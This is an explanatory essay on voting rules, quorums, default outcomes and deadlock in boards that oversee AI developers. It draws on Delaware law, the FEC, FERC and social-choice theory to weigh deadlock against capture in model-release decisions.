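# Board rules that prevent deadlock in AI oversight bodies

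## Deadlock, capture and the boards that oversee AI

An oversight board is a small group that checks the decisions of an organisation it does not run from day to day. Several now oversee the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some can delay or stop the release of a new model (a trained AI system), while others can only advise. Nearly all decide by voting, under written rules that set who sits on the board, how many members must attend and how many must agree.

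The rules of an AI oversight board can fail in two ways. *Deadlock* occurs when a board cannot make a decision it is responsible for because its votes split, too few members take part or seats stay empty. *Capture* occurs when one group controls a board that exists to check that group's interests. A rule that guards against one often makes the other more likely, so anyone who writes or judges the rules has to consider both.

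### How a small board takes a valid decision

A board's *authorised seats* are all the seats its rules provide for, filled or vacant. Its *members in office* are the people who currently fill them. Each seat has an *appointer*, the person or body entitled to fill it, and when an appointer is slow to fill a vacancy, the board has fewer members in office than authorised seats. Suppose a board has seven authorised seats and five members in office, and three of the five come to a meeting.

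If a board has seven seats but only five directors in office, and three of them attend a meeting, their power to act depends first on the *quorum*, the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. In Delaware, the US state where both OpenAI and Anthropic have incorporated, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* sets the ordinary quorum at a majority of the total number of directors. That is four of seven, so three cannot make a valid decision. A company's bylaws (its internal rules) may lower the quorum to as little as one third of the total, which would be three of seven. The D.C. Code's *§ 29–406.24. Quorum and voting*, which covers nonprofit corporations in the US capital, requires only a majority of the directors in office, so three of five would be enough. For business corporations, the D.C. Code's *§ 29–306.24. Quorum and voting* uses the fixed number of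 directors if the board has one, so three would fall short on a board fixed at seven.

A board's actions can be invalid if it lacks a quorum. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, the last remaining director of a three-seat board had issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery held both actions invalid because one director out of three was not a quorum.

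Once a quorum is present, a member makes a *motion*, a proposal worded so that the others can accept or reject it, such as "that the company may release this model". The members then debate it and vote. Debate is part of what makes the result valid. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Robert's Rules of Order, the standard American manual of meeting procedure, approvals that a chair collects from members one at a time do not make a board decision, even if every member agrees. Delaware law is more lenient and lets a board act without a meeting, but only if all its members consent in writing.

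A majority means more than half, and the difficulty is deciding half of what. There are three usual bases, and each gives a different answer in the example. The table assumes that the bylaws set the quorum at three.

| Base for the majority | Number in the example | Votes needed | Can the three who came pass a motion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members present | 3 | 2 | Yes, even with one against |
| Members in office | 5 | 3 | Only if all three agree |
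| Authorised seats | 7 | 4 | No |

Delaware's ordinary rule for a board vote is the first row, so two people could commit a company with seven board seats. Lawmakers often keep the stricter base for more important decisions. *The Case of the Insufficient Majority*, from California Corporate & Securities Law, gives an example from California company law. If four of seven authorised directors are present, three can take most decisions, but they cannot set up a board committee, which requires a majority of the authorised number.

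Under all three bases in the table, an abstention has the same effect as a "no" vote, even though members who abstain often think they are staying neutral. It adds nothing towards the number of votes needed and does not lower that number. An abstention has no effect only where the rules count votes cast, which is the usual case in Robert's Rules of Order. When ministers of the European Union's member states vote by qualified majority, an abstention counts against the proposal, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, but it does not prevent a decision that needs unanimity.

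On a small board, the chair normally votes like any other member and announces the result. If a motion fails by five votes to two, the board has refused it and is not deadlocked.

### Four situations that people call deadlock

The word "deadlock" covers at least four situations with different causes, and a rule that fixes one may not help with another. All of them have occurred at the US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates money in federal election campaigns. The FEC has six seats, no more than three of which may go to one party, and most substantive decisions need four votes in favour.

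The most familiar kind of deadlock is a tied vote, in which the members present divide evenly. In *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)*, Garrett (2009), an analyst at the research service of the US Congress, counted the commission's deadlocked votes between July 2008 and June 2009. They occurred in about 13% of enforcement matters and 17% of requests for legal advice, but in none of the four votes on new regulations, so the commission was far from paralyzed. The count includes three-to-two splits, in which one side won more votes but fell short of the four required. An odd number of voters therefore doesn't prevent deadlock when the rules require a set number of votes. To break true ties, some boards give one member, usually the chair, an extra *casting vote*.

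A quorum is missing when enough members are in office but too few attend, because others are ill, have a conflict of interest or choose not to come. In the seven-seat example, with five members in office and Delaware's ordinary quorum of four, any two members can stop all business by staying away. The members can fix this themselves by attending.

Attendance rules can't fix an unfilled seat, because filling it is up to the appointer. The president nominates FEC commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Departures cut the commission from six members to three between January and April 2025, and to two that October (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*), leaving it without the four votes that decisions of substance require. After a year without a quorum, one of the remaining commissioners wrote that six commissioners would be best "but we'll take four" (Broussard, 2026, *Statement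 on One Year Without Quorum*). On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). If they join the two commissioners who remained in late 2025, the commission will have four members, and every decision of substance will need all four votes. Vacancies therefore do damage well before a board becomes unable to act, because each empty seat moves a fixed voting threshold closer to unanimity.

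In the last situation, a minority uses a veto that the rules were meant to give it. The smallest group that can prevent a decision by withholding its votes is a *blocking minority*, and on a full FEC it is three members. Decisions need four votes and no party may hold more than three seats, so no party can decide alone. Smith (2024), a former chairman of the commission, calls the resulting ties "a feature, not a bug" in *FEC shows how (and why) bipartisanship can still work*. Smith argues that neither party's candidates would accept rulings on their campaigns from a body that the other party controlled, so a commission able to act without both parties would have no legitimacy. The European Union similarly gives each member state a veto over foreign policy, the admission of new members and some taxes, which the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?* describes as matters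 that member states consider sensitive.

The opposing view has some merit. In one matter that Garrett describes, a former congressional candidate's committee had agreed to a penalty and sent the cheque, but the commission deadlocked and had to refund it. Two commissioners complained that the violation was clear and undisputed, while three others answered that rigid enforcement of very technical rules was unfair to inexperienced candidates. Smith argues that ties often come from unclear law, and Garrett's evidence partly supports this, since the stalled cases involved unsettled policy questions. But the commissioners voted in party blocs in every one of those cases, and unclear law alone would not produce that pattern.

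People's opinion of a veto also tends to depend on whether their side holds power. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* accuses two campaigners of demanding a more decisive commission for years, then praising bipartisan enforcement once Donald Trump had won a second term. The piece treats this as hypocrisy, but it could equally support Smith's point that people want a veto when the other side holds power.

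A blocked decision is a veto rather than a breakdown if the rule's drafters meant this group to be able to stop this kind of decision and chose the *default outcome*, which is what happens if the board makes no decision. The FEC is weak on the second condition. Garrett notes that some campaign lawyers read a deadlock as room to test the limits of the law, while others regard the question as still open.

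### Five kinds of body, and what each can stop

A company's board of directors has the widest formal power. Delaware law places the business under the board's direction, so the board can stop a release, cancel a project or dismiss the chief executive. But that power can be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, and he was back four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

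Some boards hand safety questions to a committee of a few directors. In Delaware such a committee can exercise most of the board's powers, though it cannot, for example, change the bylaws. Its power to stop a decision depends on what the board has delegated to it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) allows OpenAI's safety committee, which belongs to the board of the company's nonprofit parent, to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Ties and absences are a particular problem for small committees. One with four members can split two to two, and a single absence removes a quarter of the votes.

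An outside trust is a separate legal body with the right to choose some of a company's directors. Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Such a trust cannot itself stop a model's release, and Anthropic's has no formal means of imposing its view on the company (jeanne-s, 2026). It influences the company through the directors it appoints, which is too slow if the disputed release is a week away.

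Internal review panels consist of employees who assess a model before release and report to management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, evaluates risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders (OpenAI, 2025). Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, say the main advantage of internal panels is access to information. But management can disband these panels, and they cannot enforce their decisions. Outside ethics boards can have more power if a contract binds the company to their rulings, as with the board that reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Without such a contract, resigning may be their members' strongest form of protest. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their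 public protest effectively ended the board.

A public regulator draws its power from statute and does not need the company's agreement. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has had enforcement powers over such models since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but it says its AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks. A regulator led by several commissioners, such as the FEC, can deadlock like any other board. Having a single head prevents ties, but then one appointment determines the regulator's entire leadership.

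### A board of five

A five-member board faces the same trade-off. If every decision needs all five votes and each member independently objects to one proposal in ten, the board will approve only about 59% of proposals (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Real members do not judge independently, as the FEC's party blocs show, but a board that needs unanimity is still easily paralysed. If the chair decides alone, the board will almost never stall, but anyone who wants to control it needs to win over only one person.

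If a five-member board must be unanimous, an outsider trying to capture it needs all five members to force a decision through but only one to block it. Suppose a company may release its model unless the board votes unanimously to stop it. The company then needs only one sympathetic member, just as it would if a chair decided alone. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction, which is what the company wants here. If three of the five votes are enough to decide, an outsider needs three members either to force a decision through or to block it.

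## Deciding what happens when the board cannot decide

If a company may release its model unless all five board members vote to stop it, the default outcome matters as much as the voting threshold, because the company can go ahead whenever the board fails to agree. A single sympathetic member is then enough to allow the release, which would not be true if the company needed all five votes before releasing anything.

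Drafters of board rules should settle the default, meaning what happens if the board cannot decide, before the quorum, the voting threshold or the method of breaking ties. Those rules affect how often the board fails to decide, while the default determines who benefits when it fails. If the rules don't specify a default, it is usually whatever the company already planned to do.

### Approving a release or objecting to one

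Most release rules take one of two forms. Under "no release without approval", the company waits until the board votes yes. Under "release unless stopped", the company gives notice and goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it.

On a seven-member board where everyone votes yes or no, requiring four votes to approve a release gives the same result as requiring four votes to stop one. The results can differ when members are missing. The table compares the two rules for a board with seven authorised seats, five members in office and a fixed four-vote requirement.

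| Members for release | Members against | No release without approval | Release unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 1 or 0 | Released | Released |
| 3 | 2 | Held back | Released |
| 2 | 3 | Held back | Released |
| 0 or 1 | 5 or 4 | Held back | Held back |

In the second row, the approval rule blocks a release that most members favour, and in the third row, the other rule allows a release that most members oppose. When only three members are in office, neither side can reach four votes, so the approval rule blocks every release and the other rule allows every release.

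If releases need the board's approval, a board that cannot decide blocks harmless updates along with dangerous ones. Managers under commercial pressure then have a reason to bypass the board, perhaps by calling a release a "preview" outside its remit or by pressing to change the rules. If releases go ahead unless the board objects, they continue on schedule during a deadlock, and outsiders may not notice that nobody is checking them.

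The approval rule also gives the company a reason to fill vacancies quickly, because it cannot release anything while the board cannot decide. If it could release everything in the meantime, it would gain from each empty seat, and if it appoints some of the members, it could leave those seats empty. This is a good argument for the approval rule, provided the company can't fill the seats with people who will always agree with it.

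### Tied votes at the Federal Election Commission

The FEC needs four votes to act, so a three-to-three split means no enforcement. On May 20, 2021, the commissioners split evenly on complaints about Senator Rick Scott's campaign and a political committee that supported him, then voted to close the file, according to the FEC's summary of the case. The result was the same as if the three commissioners who opposed an investigation had won the vote.

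Three members of the US Federal Election Commission gave Congress figures on how often it deadlocks (Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, in *Supplemental Responses*). The figures cover 451 enforcement matters that the commission discussed in closed session from April 2019 and had closed by May 2023. In 289 of them (64%), at least one vote ended without four commissioners on either side. In 64 (14%), every vote except the one to close the file ended that way.

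The three commissioners argued that these figures exaggerate the problem. Members often propose motions they expect to lose, to record their first preference, and the count leaves out 168 matters that the commission settled in a single vote without a closed-session discussion. Including those matters lowers the shares to 46.7% and 10.3%. The second figure is the better measure of deadlock, since a lost motion does no harm if the commission later agrees.

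A high overall rate of agreement can hide deadlocks on the most important matters. Federal Election Commission members told Congress in 2023 that they had agreed across party lines in over 90% of about 500 recent matters. In *The Agency That's Supposed To Provide Election Oversight Badly Needs Oversight*, the Campaign Legal Center calls that figure misleading because easy cases inflate it, and says the commission almost never investigates major violations, such as secret spending. An AI oversight board could similarly agree on nine routine releases and deadlock on the one that worried people.

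A record of few deadlocks does not show that the default is harmless either. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the commission deadlocked on 1% of its 2,600 enforcement votes in the four years ending in 2007, and on more than 13% of 760 in the next four years. The voting rules were the same in both periods and had always allowed this many ties.

People who benefit from a default also learn to plan around it. A campaign unsure whether something is legal can ask the FEC for an advisory opinion. Inside Political Law's *The FEC Where a Tie Can Be Almost a Win* (2014) advises all but the most cautious clients to treat a three-to-three vote as permission to go ahead. The commissioners who sided with the client would presumably do so again in an enforcement case, so four votes against the client are unlikely. The FEC's *Testimony Before the Committee on House Administration* (2023) describes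 a later tie, in which a member of Congress asked about using campaign funds for overnight childcare while travelling for other candidates' events and no answer received four votes.

### A tie that approved a pricing rule

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates wholesale electricity prices in the United States. It has five seats and a quorum of three, and a majority of the members present decides, so four commissioners can tie. A utility gives 60 days' notice of a rate change, and if the commission does not act in that time, the change takes effect.

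PJM, which manages the electricity grid for about 50 million people in the eastern United States, pays power producers in advance for a promise to supply electricity when needed. Under its minimum offer price rule, PJM raised bids that it considered artificially low. In December 2019 FERC voted two to one to order PJM to extend the rule to new and existing plants with state subsidies. On July 30, 2021, PJM filed a much narrower version, under which subsidised wind farms and nuclear plants could bid without having their bids raised, according to Utility Dive.

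FERC then had four commissioners, who split two to two. FERC's *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021) announced that the new rule had taken effect because the commission had not acted. A tie was therefore enough to remove a broad rule that a majority had imposed. RTO Insider reported that FERC's chair said "good riddance" to the old rule, and that a new electricity market in the Southeast went ahead after another tie.

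Until 2018, nobody could challenge such an outcome in court. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), a case about a 2014 electricity auction in New England, a federal appeals court held that a deadlock was not a decision, so the court had nothing to review. It added that any unfairness was for Congress to fix. Congress did so in October 2018 (Gibson Dunn, 2018). If the 60 days run out because of a two-to-two split or a missing quorum, the law now treats the inaction as an order accepting the change. Each commissioner must put a written explanation on record. Opponents may ask the commission to reconsider and, if it fails to act within 30 days, go to court. Senator Ed Markey wanted to give consumers a way to challenge rate increases, according to Mondaq's *Congress Passes Energy Legislation on FERC's Merger Review and Judicial Review*.

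The Third Circuit issued the first ruling under the new law on December 1, 2023, in *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC*. Associations of power producers argued that a tied commission has no reasons of its own, so judges must strike down any change that results from a tie. The court answered that this would let anyone cancel such a change by asking for review. It relied on the commissioners' written statements, applied the deferential test it uses for ordinary FERC orders, and let PJM's rule stand.

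In *Statement of Commissioner James P. Danly*, one of the commissioners who had opposed the rule objects that FERC's lawyers should not defend in court a position that the commission considered but did not adopt. The objection has some force, since two of the four members end up speaking for the whole commission. But without those two members' statements, a court would have no reasons to examine.

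A tie defeats a proposal at the FEC and approves one at FERC, yet the regulated party gained in both cases. This is because at the FEC someone else asks the commission to act against a campaign, while at FERC the company makes the proposal itself. Anyone writing rules for an AI board should therefore check whether the developer or the regulator needs the votes. The evidence from both commissions mainly concerns cases where the regulator needs them, which is closer to a rule that lets a developer release a system unless the board stops it than to one that requires the board's approval first.

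### How a bad default helps whoever makes the proposal

Defaults also affect the proposals that pass, because members compare each one with what will happen if they reject it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this for public spending. One party, the *agenda setter*, makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and the voters choose between it and a fallback fixed by law. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want. Each voter has a preferred amount and is less satisfied the further spending is from it.

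Suppose a five-member AI board votes on the budget of its own testing staff, and the members prefer $4 million, $6 million, $8 million, $10 million and $12 million. The head of the staff proposes a budget, which needs three votes to pass. If it fails, a fallback budget takes effect. Members accept any proposal at least as close to their preference as the fallback is. With a fallback of $6 million, the member who prefers $8 million will accept up to $10 million. The two members who want more will also accept $10 million, so that budget can pass. For any fallback up to $8 million, the highest budget that can pass is $16 million minus the fallback.

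| Budget if the members reject the proposal | Highest budget that can pass |
|---|---|
| $8 million | $8 million |
| $6 million | $10 million |
| $4 million | $12 million |
| Nothing | $16 million |

If the fallback is no money, the head of staff can get $16 million, $4 million more than any member wants. All five would prefer $12 million, but none can propose it. Romer and Rosenthal give a similar example in which three voters must decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more they approve, although its condition does not affect the best size for the new one. Romer and Rosenthal also warn that "zero-base" budgeting, which makes a programme justify all its funding afresh, can strengthen the agencies it is meant to discipline.

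Before 1987, when Oregon voters rejected a school district's proposed budget, the fallback was often little or no money. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited the districts' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

The model assumes a single proposer and a single vote. If any member of the board could propose another figure, majority voting would move the budget towards the middle member's $8 million. Romer and Rosenthal see one advantage in controlling the agenda: it always produces a decision, whereas open voting can cycle without settling when the fallback is one of the options. A board that allows amendments accepts some risk of deadlock to protect itself against its proposer.

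The same reasoning applies to releases, where the company's managers make the proposal and usually want less testing than the board does. Suppose the middle member wants eight weeks of testing. If a "no" vote would kill the model for good, and the member thinks that is as bad as testing for five weeks too few, managers can win the member's vote by offering three weeks. If a "no" vote only delays the decision by a month while managers revise the plan, and the member thinks that is as bad as losing two weeks of testing, managers must offer at least six. An approval rule therefore works better when a "no" vote postpones a release rather than cancelling it. Under "release unless stopped", managers need not offer any testing if they expect the board to lack the votes to stop them.

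### Different defaults for different decisions

A board can set different defaults for different kinds of decisions, as FERC does. A utility's own filing takes effect if the commission does nothing, but when someone complains about an existing rate, the commission can change it only after finding it unjust. The 2019 order on PJM's pricing rule began with such a complaint, so a tie that year would have left the old rule in place.

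An AI board's rules for deadlock should depend mainly on whether a mistake can be undone and who can end the deadlock. A company can release a model a month late, but it cannot recall one once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make the model work. So when the board cannot agree on a release, the default should be to wait. When the model is already in use, the default should be to continue on the existing conditions, because customers may depend on the model and would otherwise lose it without warning after a tied vote. If new evidence of danger appears, fewer members than a normal vote requires could be allowed to suspend the model for, say, two weeks, after which the suspension would end unless the board voted to extend it.

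For the budget, the Oregon evidence supports carrying over the previous year's amount. If the budget instead fell to zero, a hostile company could cut off the board's funding by stalling, and an ambitious head of staff could demand too much. Inflation erodes a carried-over budget, so the rules should adjust for it. For appointments, a holdover rule keeps the seat filled by letting a member stay until a successor arrives, but it also lets an appointer who likes the current member keep them by delaying.

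A default also needs a deadline, because without one nobody can tell when the board has failed to decide. A board with an approval rule could otherwise block a release by never voting on it, and the company would have no decision to contest. A deadline is riskier under an objection rule because the company can file while a seat is empty or members are away. Starting the clock only when the company has handed over its full test results reduces this risk. Stopping the clock whenever the board lacks a quorum would reduce it further, but would also let members delay a release by staying away. Under an approval rule, the end of the period can lead to a second vote or an outside review instead of a release. The rules could also require every member to explain a deadlock in writing, as in the 2018 electricity law, which would take little effort.

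### Deadlock as a weapon

A cautious default lets a minority exploit deadlock. Members who oppose a release can block it without persuading anyone, by withholding their votes or staying away, and an appointer who opposes it can leave seats empty. On the board with five members in office and a four-vote threshold, any two members can hold up a release and demand something in return. Raising the threshold gives a minority more power because it widens the range of positions that the board cannot change by vote.

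The FEC shows how much power a tied vote can give the members who block action. After the commission tied on the Scott complaints, the commissioners who had blocked one of them cited *prosecutorial discretion*, an agency's freedom to choose which cases to pursue. In January 2024 an appeals court held that this prevented it from reviewing the dismissal, though it did review the dismissal of the other complaint, which the same commissioners had rejected on legal grounds. The political committee that brought the case said such rulings gave a partisan bloc a "judicial kill switch", according to a report in End Citizens United's *In the News*. In October 2024 the court vacated its judgment and agreed to rehear the case before all its judges.

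A default that lets a release proceed when the board deadlocks also gives a minority the power to decide the outcome. If a board with five members in office needs four votes to stop a release, any two members friendly to the company can block that vote. The drafter can only choose which minority has this power. For releases, it is safer to give it to members who want to wait, because a later vote can end a delay. This argument weakens as the delay grows, and weakens further if competitors release similar models in the meantime, because holding one model back then does little for safety.

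A drafter can also limit members' ability to use deadlock to block action. In asking for the rehearing, End Citizens United PAC (2024) argued that Congress knew a commission that needs bipartisan agreement would deadlock, so it let courts push the commission to act and let private parties sue when it refused. Smith defends the FEC's requirement of broad agreement, and such a requirement is reasonable for an AI board too, but it leaves a company without an answer when two members refuse to explain themselves.

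An AI board could keep the cautious default for releases, require members who block one to give safety-related reasons, and send the matter to an outside reviewer after a fixed period. The reviewer should be able to reject reasons that appeal only to discretion, because such appeals made the FEC's ties hard to challenge. Someone other than the company should choose the reviewer. Otherwise, the company could wait for the period to end and get its release approved by a reviewer who favors it.

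## Setting the number of votes needed

The number of votes needed affects how often a board falls back on its default outcome and how many members an outsider must win over to control it. On a seven-member board, a simple majority is four votes. A higher requirement, such as two thirds, is a *supermajority*. Throughout this section, all seven members are assumed to be in office and to vote yes or no.

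### Reasons to decide by simple majority

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must treat all members alike, treat both options alike and give a definite result for every combination of votes. It must also respond to a change of mind, so that if the votes are tied and one member switches, the side that gains the vote wins. In *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, List calls these conditions procedural because they concern how a group decides, not whether it decides well.

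A drafter who wants a supermajority has to give up one of the four conditions in May's theorem. Requiring five votes to approve a release, for example, treats releasing and waiting differently. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the drafter needs a reason for it. On an AI board, the difficulty of undoing a release may be a good one.

The political scientist Douglas Rae asked in 1969 which voting rule a member would choose before knowing what questions would come up. Suppose each of seven members is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. A given member is on the winning side 66% of the time if a proposal needs four votes, 62% if it needs five, 55% if it needs six and 51% if it needs all seven. Rae conjectured that majority rule always does best on this measure, and Michael Taylor proved it the same year.

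*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives a short proof of a more general version, in which some members are more inclined to favour change than others. For any set of votes, following the larger side satisfies the most members, so a rule that always does this also satisfies the most members on average.

The proof assumes that being overruled is equally bad for both sides, which may not be true in safety decisions. If members who want to stop a release lose twice as much when overruled as members who want it to go ahead, three votes to stop outweigh four to proceed, by six to four, so three votes should be enough to stop it.

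May and Rae studied whether members get what they want, while the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet had asked in 1785 whether a group is likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents his jury theorem, which assumes that each juror has an equal, independent and better-than-random chance of being right. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each member is right 80% of the time, a majority of three members is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of seven 96.7%. Independence here means that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely, a condition that is hard to meet when members read the same test reports.

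### Reasons to ask for more than a majority

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that the best voting threshold minimizes the sum of the losses members expect from decisions made without their consent and the effort of reaching agreement. The expected losses shrink as the threshold rises, but the effort grows, and it grows fastest near unanimity, where each remaining member can hold out for concessions. The best threshold differs from one kind of decision to another, and a simple majority has no special status.

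Buchanan and Tullock's argument needs an adjustment for an oversight board, because they counted the losses that fall on the voters. If a dangerous model gets out, most of the harm falls on people who have no vote on the board. Members who weighed only their own losses would require too few votes to approve a release.

Majority rule also has a weakness when there are more than two options. Suppose a board can release a model to everyone, release it to a limited group or hold it back, and the members rank the options as follows.

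| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Full release | Limited release | Hold back |
| Two | Limited release | Hold back | Full release |
| Two | Hold back | Full release | Limited release |

The last two members may think that a limited release carries most of the risk of a full release but little of the benefit. In pairwise votes, full release beats limited release by five to two, limited release beats holding back by five to two, and holding back beats full release by four to three. This is a *voting cycle*, in which a majority prefers another option to whatever the board chooses.

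A cycle lets a chair who knows the members' rankings choose the result by setting the order of the votes. If the board first chooses between full and limited release, full release wins and then loses to holding the model back. If it starts with holding back against full release, limited release wins in the end. If it starts with limited release against holding back, full release wins in the end.

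Raising the threshold to five removes this cycle, because only four members prefer holding back to full release. In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura worked out how many options a board can consider without risking a cycle. For a rule that needs *q* votes out of *n*, the *Nakamura number* is *n*/(*n* − *q*), rounded up. If the board has fewer options than that number, no cycle can occur, whatever the members' rankings.

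In a cycle, every option loses to another, and each defeat takes a group of at least *q* members who prefer the winner. A member who belonged to all these groups would prefer, for example, A to B, B to C and C to A, which no consistent person does. So every member must be missing from at least one group. Because each group leaves out at most *n* − *q* members, it takes at least *n*/(*n* − *q*) groups to leave out everybody.

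| Votes needed out of seven | 7/(7 − *q*) | Nakamura number | Most options with no risk of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

If a decision needs all seven votes, every member belongs to every winning group, so cycles cannot occur. A four-vote rule cannot produce a cycle when the only options are releasing a model and holding it back. A board that also considers a limited release needs either a five-vote rule, which rules out a cycle among the three options, or a fixed order of voting that the chair cannot change.

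Cycles are less likely than this worst case suggests. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) starts from a result that Duncan Black published in 1948. If the options lie along a line and each member likes them less the further they are from a favourite point, the middle member's favourite beats every alternative by simple majority. In the example, full release, limited release and holding back run from least to most cautious, but a cycle arises because two members like the middle option, limited release, least.

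The guarantee no longer holds when a decision has more than one dimension, such as the length of testing and the number of users. Caplin and Nalebuff proved that, with any number of dimensions, no alternative can beat the average voter's favourite position if it needs 64% of the vote to win. They assume, roughly, that opinions cluster around a centre and do not split into opposed camps. On a seven-member board, 64% means five votes. But the result describes large electorates with smoothly spread opinions, so it is only a guide for seven people. A board that splits into blocs, as the FEC's commissioners did, would not meet the clustering condition.

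Joseph Greenberg's earlier result, from 1979, applies to groups of any size and allows opposed camps. It assumes only that no member who likes two policies thinks a compromise between them is worse than both. *Bounds for the Nakamura Number* (2017) explains that the result comes down to computing Nakamura's number. For seven members, four votes guarantee a stable outcome when policies vary along one dimension, five votes when they vary along two, and six votes when they vary along up to five.

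### What a higher threshold locks in place

The drawback of this stability is that the board may be unable to leave a bad policy. Suppose seven members prefer 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 weeks of testing before each release, respectively, and each likes a policy less the further it is from their preferred length. The current policy stays in force unless enough members agree on another.

If the current policy is six weeks, four members want more testing and two want less. If changing the policy takes four votes, the four can lengthen the tests. If it takes five, neither side has enough votes, so the policy stays at six weeks even though most of the board thinks that is too short.

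| Votes needed | Members at the ends of the locked range | Policies the board cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fourth only | 8 weeks |
| 5 | Third to fifth | 6 to 10 weeks |
| 6 | Second to sixth | 4 to 12 weeks |
| 7 | First to seventh | 2 to 14 weeks |

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel used this reasoning to explain gridlock in the US Congress. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes, and overriding a president's veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so policies that lie between the positions of the decisive members survive even when most legislators dislike them. George Tsebelis argued more generally in *Veto Players* (2002) that change becomes harder as more people have to agree to it and as their views move further apart.

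The distance between members' preferences matters as much as the threshold. If the third, fourth and fifth members want 7, 8 and 9 weeks, a five-vote rule locks only the range from 7 to 9. If three members want 2 weeks, one wants 8 and three want 14, the same rule locks everything from 2 to 14. Drafters who expect appointers to choose members from opposed camps should be wary of requiring a supermajority for ordinary business.

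A locked range also slows the board's response to evidence. Suppose the policy requires eight weeks of testing, and a worrying incident leads every member to want two weeks more. The middle member now wants ten. A board that needs four votes moves to ten weeks, but one that needs five stays at eight, because only four members want longer tests. The board that needs five votes can change the policy only once opinion has moved by more than two weeks.

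The same inertia protects a sound policy against capture. Suppose instead that the company replaces the member who wants 14 weeks of testing with one who wants 2. Four members now want to cut testing from eight weeks to six. They succeed if four votes are enough and fail if the rules require five.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A board voting on whether to stop a release can err by letting a dangerous model out or by holding back a safe one. Suppose each member independently spots a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm over a safe model 20% of the time. The binomial formula gives the chance of each possible number of alarms, which can be used to calculate how well the board as a whole performs.

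| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.96% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 57.7% | 0.04% |

The table also covers boards that must approve a release, because requiring five votes to approve lets any three members stop the release. A five-vote approval rule therefore catches 99.5% of dangers, while a rule that needs five votes to stop a release catches 85.2%. Drafters who write "five votes" without saying whether the votes are needed to approve or to stop a release could be choosing either rule.

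The best row depends on how common dangers are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by four, because a member is four times as likely to raise one over a dangerous model as over a safe one, and each silence divides the odds by four. If one release in twenty is dangerous, the odds start at 1 to 19. Three alarms and four silences make the odds 1 to 76, or about a 1.3% chance of danger, so letting three members stop a release is worthwhile if missing a danger does more than 76 times as much harm as a needless stop. With four alarms and three silences, the odds are 4 to 19, and missing a danger only has to do about five times as much harm as a needless stop.

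A ratio of 76 is easy to accept for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, if a needless stop lasts two weeks. It is harder to accept for a model that sometimes gives bad tax advice. The number of votes needed could reasonably vary with the kind of danger members report, provided that someone other than the company classifies the danger.

All these figures depend on independence, but Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this assumption fails in many expert panels. Jurors who hear the same evidence are independent only in how they interpret it. If the evidence is misleading, it misleads them all, and adding jurors does not help.

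The effect on an AI board can be large. Suppose the members all rely on one company test report, which is wrong in 10% of cases, making a dangerous model look safe or a safe one look dangerous. Each member reads the report correctly 87.5% of the time. Individually, each member still spots 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm over 20% of safe ones, as before.

| Votes needed to stop | Dangers stopped, independent evidence | Dangers stopped, shared report | Safe releases stopped, independent evidence | Safe releases stopped, shared report |
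|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.5% | 90.4% | 14.8% | 14.2% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 89.5% | 3.3% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.8% | 0.5% | 9.6% |

When members share a report, a board that requires four votes misses about one danger in ten, three times as many as before. Lowering the threshold to three votes barely helps, because almost all the remaining misses come from the report. The board would gain far more from a second source of evidence than from any change in its voting rule.

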